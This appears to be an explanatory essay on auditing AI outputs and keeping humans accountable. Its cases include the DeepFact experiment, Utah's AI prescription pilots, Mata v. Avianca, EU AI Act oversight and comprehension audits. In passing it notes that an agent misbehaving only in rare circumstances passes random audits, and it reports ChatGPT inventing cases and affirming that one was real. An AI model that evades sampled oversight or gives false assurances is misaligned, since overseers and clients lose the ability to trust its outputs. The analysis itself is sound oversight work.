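The evidence favours having specialists audit disputed evidence rather than inspect every output first. In the *DeepFact* experiment, specialists spent 65.5% of their time on the first round, checking unaided, and their labels were 60.8% accurate. The three audits took the remaining 34.5% and raised accuracy by 30 percentage points. The number of claims needing a specialist's attention fell from 621 in the first round to 182 in the last.

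However, the disputes in those audits arose because a specialist had already judged every claim independently in the unaided first round. A company that drops this step would have to find disputes by comparing AI systems with each other, and models tend to make some of the same mistakes. None of these experiments tested specialists who audited disputes between AI systems without first judging the claims themselves. Until one does, it would be prudent to have people judge some outputs, including ones the AI is confident about, before they see any AI verdict.

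AI may also be able to do part of the auditor's job, since two agents did better when one audited the other than when either worked alone. Huang and colleagues plan to have agents do most future audits and to bring specialists back for periodic checks, including a new audit whenever more than 5% of the verdicts have changed. But people wrote the known-answer items used to show that the agents were reliable, and specialists who later reviewed these items agreed with 99.3% of the answers.

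This success was shown only for questions with answers in the published literature. Huang and colleagues told the specialists to avoid questions that called for predictions or opinions. A person auditing the hospital's report on head-scan software could use the same method to check the accuracy figures, but nobody has measured how well it would work for checking the recommendation to buy.

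## When people must still answer for the result

The hospital in the earlier example must decide whether to buy the head-scan software, even though neither a tool nor an auditor can confirm that it should. People often rely on things they haven't checked. A patient takes a pill without testing it, partly because inspectors sample the factory's output and partly because the manufacturer can be sued if a batch is contaminated. Arrangements like these are trust mechanisms, and each one addresses a different failure that can remain after an AI checks its work against tools.

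### Audit, sign-off, liability, replication and appeal

In a sampled audit, people examine a random selection of the outputs that the loop accepted. This measures the residual error and can reveal that a checker has become less reliable since its last test. It does not catch wrong outputs outside the sample.

Accountable sign-off means a named person approves an output and answers for it. It addresses the risk that everyone assumes someone else has checked the output. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for a decision checked more and deferred less to automation. Sign-off does not provide a real check if the signer lacks the time or knowledge to review the output.

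Liability makes whoever runs the system pay for the harm it causes. Without it, a company saves money on every check it drops, while its customers are harmed by the extra errors. But liability applies only after the harm, and only if the victim can discover the error and trace it to the company. A patient who gets a slightly less suitable acne cream may never find out that there was an error.

Independent replication means someone else repeats the work, preferably with different methods or data. It can expose mistakes that the generator and the checker share. Running the same program again is much weaker evidence, because it will repeat any mistake in the program. Ding and colleagues classed nine research systems as closing the whole research loop themselves, but seven of them did so only through mechanical re-runs.

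An appeal lets a person affected by a decision ask someone else to reconsider it. Appeals can catch false alarms, which an audit of accepted outputs would miss. If a system wrongly rejects an application for benefits, the applicant is often the first to notice. People can also use appeals to get an explanation, but appeals help only those who know a decision was made and have the means to contest it.

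A company doesn't need all five for every task. The table lists conditions that call for at least one of them.

| Condition | Example | Suitable mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| An error would be costly or irreversible | Prescribing a drug that could harm a pregnancy | Sign-off before the system acts |
| The loop has low coverage | It checks a report's prices but not its recommendation | Sign-off by someone who has judged the rest |
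| Nobody has measured the checker on this kind of work | A checker tested on adults' scans now handles children's | Audit of a new sample |
| Someone gains by deceiving the checker | A vendor's AI system writes the safety report on its own product | Replication by an outsider, liability |
| People disagree about values | How many false alarms are worth one more bleed found | A decision by an accountable person or body |
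| Someone is owed a reason | An insurer refuses to pay for a treatment | Appeal to someone who can explain and change the decision |

Where none of these conditions holds, extra approvals mostly take up time and tire reviewers. For example, nobody needs to approve each step of a proof that Lean's kernel has accepted.

### What a clean audit proves

If auditors examine 300 randomly chosen outputs and find no errors, they can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. This is because, at a true error rate of 1%, the chance of drawing 300 correct outputs is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. When n outputs contain no errors, the limit is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A single error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

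This calculation assumes that auditors notice every error they see. If they catch only a share d of them, the limit becomes roughly 3/(dn).

| Outputs audited, no errors found | Limit if auditors catch every error | Limit if they catch 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% |

A catch rate of 60% is not very pessimistic, since the specialists who checked research reports for *DeepFact* missed more than a quarter of the planted errors in their own fields. A company can estimate d by hiding items with known answers among the real ones, but that estimate is also uncertain. If auditors catch 30 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 45%, which would raise the limit for 300 outputs to 2.2%.

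The limit applies only to the mix of work that the auditors sampled. If the 300 outputs were spread evenly over ten kinds of task, the auditors checked only 30 of each kind, and finding no errors in 30 outputs can't rule out a 9% error rate for that kind. The audit is also weak evidence about a new version of the model.

### Errors too rare to find by sampling

Suppose one output in 20,000 causes a catastrophe. An audit of 300 random outputs has only a 1.5% chance of including one, so it will almost certainly miss the problem. If the system then produces a million outputs, about 50 will cause catastrophes. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one beforehand, auditors would need to read about 60,000 outputs, or about 100,000 if they notice only 60% of the errors they read.

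Rare errors may account for most of the expected harm. If an ordinary error costs $100 and affects 1% of outputs, it adds an average of $1 per output. A catastrophe that costs $10 million and affects one output in 20,000 adds $500. An audit that accurately measures the cost of ordinary errors could still miss the cost of catastrophes entirely.

An AI agent that misbehaves only in rare circumstances looks reliable in nearly every random sample, so other measures work better against such errors. An operator can limit what the system is able to do, so that some mistakes become impossible, or require a person's approval before any irreversible step. Testers can search deliberately for dangerous cases. Auditors can also read more of the outputs that look risky, though this helps only if the risk is visible in advance.

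### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah is testing several of these mechanisms together. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can sign agreements, jointly with the agency that regulates a profession, that relax a state rule for up to a year while a company tests an AI service. One agreement lets the company Nolla Health issue first prescriptions for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of review:

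1. For the first 100 patients, a licensed physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
2. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily afterwards.
3. After that, a physician reviews a sample each week.

The service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). At that price, it would probably be difficult to pay a physician to read every case indefinitely.

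The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the review stages somewhat differently. In the first stage, two independent physicians must approve every prescription. A company can apply to move on only after physicians have agreed with the AI in at least 95% of cases and the system has missed no "hard stops" across hundreds of cases. A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy or severe acne, that must block the prescription or send the patient to a person. Later stages involve weekly reviews and then monthly audits of at least 10% of prescriptions.

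Agreement with clinicians is an imperfect measure of an AI's accuracy. Two good dermatologists may choose different creams, so a disagreement isn't always an error. Physicians who see the AI's recommendation before forming their own view may also agree too readily. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases, but that figure doesn't show how many of the rest would have harmed anyone.

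The hard-stop test is more relevant to serious harm, but its value depends on how many patients have a hard-stop condition. If 2% do, 500 cases would include only about ten such patients. A system that handled all ten correctly could still miss up to 26% of them in the long run, at 95% confidence. An audit of 10% of prescriptions would miss any single dangerous one nine times out of ten.

Utah therefore relies heavily on limits. Nolla's system can choose only from approved treatments that patients apply to the skin, so it can't prescribe oral drugs such as isotretinoin, a powerful acne medicine. After a severe adverse event, the company must tell the state within 24 hours and return to having physicians review every prescription. Patients can ask for a human physician at any time. These rules reduce the damage from errors the audits miss, but a mild harm that no patient reports could still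 continue for months.

The state also now requires more evidence in a separate pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. Originally, the pilot could move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medications needs 250. If there were ten equal groups, the old rule would have provided 25 cases per group. If all 25 were correct, that would be enough to rule out an error rate above about 11% for the group, while 250 correct cases would rule out a rate above about 1.2%.

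Responsibility stays with the company and a physician. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring the service and forbids it to disclaim legal liability for harm from the AI's outputs. Companies in these pilots must carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or set aside their own funds. Every prescription is issued under a human physician's name and licence.

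But in the later stages, that physician will not have seen most of the prescriptions before patients receive them. Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes a person who takes the blame for a system they could not understand or control. The physician helped set the rules and can review samples, so the term doesn't fit perfectly. Still, the signature no longer means that a physician examined the case, and a patient could easily believe it does.

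State approval may not settle every legal question either. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She asked whether the system counts as a medical device and, if so, whether it needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration before the pilot began.

### Signatures in court and oversight in EU law

Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis, regardless of who or what wrote it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, a lawyer used ChatGPT for research and filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. He had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it answered yes. A colleague had signed the brief without reading the cases. The judge fined the two lawyers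 and their firm $5,000, but wrote that there was nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool for assistance.

A search of a legal database would have exposed the invented cases, so an AI that checks its work against external tools could do that part of the inquiry well. It would be less reliable at judging whether a real decision supports the argument. Even if it did both perfectly, the court and the client would still need someone to answer for the filing.

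The European Union's AI Act instead regulates how companies design the system. Article 14 covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring and credit scoring. Developers must build these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand a system's abilities and limits, disregard or reverse its outputs, and stop it. Bodkin and colleagues note that the Act doesn't specify how much understanding is enough. For most systems, Article 14 doesn't require a person to inspect every output. A stricter rule covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

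The Act, as adopted in 2024, set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems and August 2027 for those built into regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

### Testing people and AI as one system

Laws such as Article 14 leave open how much human review a particular system needs. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose finding out by testing the AI and its human reviewers together, using a fixed rule for deciding which cases go to a person. They work at Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers.

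In their example, an AI agent reads a patient's records and answers a question, such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. The agent also states its confidence. Cases above a chosen confidence level go through automatically, and a clinician reviews the rest. If c is the share that goes through automatically, a the accuracy on those cases and h the accuracy of the human review, the reliability of the whole system is

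c × a + (1 − c) × h

The researchers used 375 cases to choose the confidence level that would meet a target with the least human review. They then tested that level, unchanged, on another 375 cases. A system qualified only if the lower end of its 95% confidence interval reached the target, which was 76% for the results below. The last column shows the lowest human accuracy at which each system would still qualify.

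| AI model | Correct without review | Cases sent to a clinician | Estimated reliability | Lower limit | Human accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 81% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69.9% | 41.6% | 79.6% | 76.4% | 89% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | did not qualify |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 76% |

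Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate on their own, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more human review because its stated confidence predicted its mistakes less well. GLM-5.2's estimated reliability was above the target, but the evidence was too weak for it to qualify. Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence took only five different values, and the only rule that worked for it was to send every case to a clinician.

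Across a range of targets, only 46% of the rules that barely met the target on the first set of cases also met it on the second. When the researchers aimed five percentage points higher on the first set, 95% of the rules met the original target on the second.

The most important weakness is that no clinicians took part. Chatrath and colleagues openly assumed that human review would be right 90% of the time. They also calculated the human accuracy that each system needs, which gives a hospital a specific threshold to test. The lowest threshold among the 16 systems was 66%, so none would qualify if the clinicians were right only 60.8% of the time, as the *DeepFact* specialists were when working alone. The two tasks are different, so this comparison doesn't predict that clinicians would fail, but it is a reason to measure their accuracy.

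Passing the test also doesn't mean the unreviewed answers are safe. By calculation, about 16% of Claude Sonnet 5's unreviewed answers in the second set were wrong. The formula counts every failure equally unless the company adds a separate limit on severe ones. Someone also has to choose the target, and the test can't show whether 76% is acceptable for patients.

A result applies only to the setup the researchers tested. If a company changes the model, its tools or the kind of patients it serves, it must rerun the cases. If it changes only the target or the assumed quality of human review, it can recalculate from the saved results. Requiring new tests is stricter than relying on a system's past record, since many companies update their models several times a year.

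### Auditing whether people understand the work

Inside AI companies, it's often unclear whether the people who approve automated research still understand it. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic reported that by August 2026 Claude led 26% of its research and development work. Anthropic defines this as Claude completing most of a task while a person supervises and approves the results. The definition doesn't require that person to understand what they approve. Bodkin and colleagues also quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

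One proposal is a comprehension audit, which resembles a doctoral oral exam. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and study it before telling the people responsible. Those people then meet the auditors at short notice to explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They can use AI to find and display material but not to answer the questions. The auditors don't expect them to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody in the field can fully do that.

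Under the proposal, at least one person must be able to explain each important aspect of the work. If nobody can, the company has to pause any release that depends on the work until someone does. A team that fails repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything, and the company might have to withdraw earlier releases. The team can appeal to a review board, but the pause stays in place during the appeal. The proposal also forbids companies to punish individuals for failing, which should make people less likely to hide what they don't know.

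A small number of audits can detect a widespread problem. If people fail to understand 25% of a company's projects, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one case. If the share is 5%, the company needs 90 audits for the same chance. The calculation assumes that the auditors recognise every failure, so it has the same weakness as the audit of 300 outputs.

An audit like this tests the condition that makes a signature useful, which neither a test suite nor a second AI reviewer can do. But people can understand a piece of work thoroughly and still overlook a mistake in it. They can also have good reason to trust work before anyone has mastered it, as they did with the Riemann hypothesis proof. Human understanding matters more for training methods, because nobody has a short, agreed statement of what makes one safe, as mathematicians had for that theorem.

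No AI company has tried comprehension audits yet, and the grading rules are untested. Auditors who depend on a company for access or income may hesitate to fail it. Competition could also lead companies to lower the standard, so Bodkin and colleagues prefer common rules backed by outside mandates.

### Who has the authority to decide

In Utah, regulators have disagreed about who should make such decisions. The state's Medical Licensing Board called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot. In its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (April 2026), the Utah Office of AI Policy pointed out that a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that the office declined to suspend the pilot and found that the platform was "operating safely at the standard of care". The board argued that it was better placed to judge whether a refill met that standard.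 In July, the board still wanted the pilot halted, according to *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026).

Better accuracy figures might narrow this disagreement but would not end it, because it is partly about who should judge the figures. Both sides assume that people should have the final say. A broader dispute is about whether people still need to have it once a checker is accurate enough.

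People who would reduce sign-off to a formality can argue that if the checker makes fewer mistakes than a physician, a physician who overrules it may make the results worse on average. Experiments have often found this when the AI was better at the task than the person working with it. If the physician never overrules the checker, the signature has no effect on the results. Waiting for sign-off can also cause harm. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that about one in three Americans live in areas with poor access to health care, and some of them may get no treatment at all if a physician must sign off first.

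This is a good argument for removing a person from routine inspection, but a weaker one for removing the person who sets the standard, since someone still has to decide what counts as an error. Past accuracy also can't guarantee future accuracy when the model or the patients change, so someone has to notice the change and be able to stop the system before more people are harmed.

Their opponents argue that the power to stop a system and the duty to answer for it do not depend on how accurate it is. A bus company with an excellent safety record still has to compensate a pedestrian injured by one of its buses, and a regulator can still take its buses off the road. People may also want to stop an accurate system, for example because they no longer accept its trade-off between missed bleeds and false alarms.

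Supporters of accurate checkers can accept all this and still argue that a person doesn't need to sign each output. A company can be liable for a prescription, and a regulator can suspend the service, without the signature of a physician who never read the prescription. Removing that signature might even make responsibility clearer, because the company could not shift the blame to an employee.

That reply is convincing for individual signatures, but people still have the power and the duty, and they now exercise them over thousands of outputs at once. They can do so only if they have reliable information and a practical alternative to the system. Utah's AI office, for instance, must by law audit the companies, so it doesn't have to rely on their monthly reports alone, and it can end an agreement at any time. A hospital that has dismissed its night-time radiologists may also have the right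 to switch off its head-scan software, but nobody would be there to read the scans.
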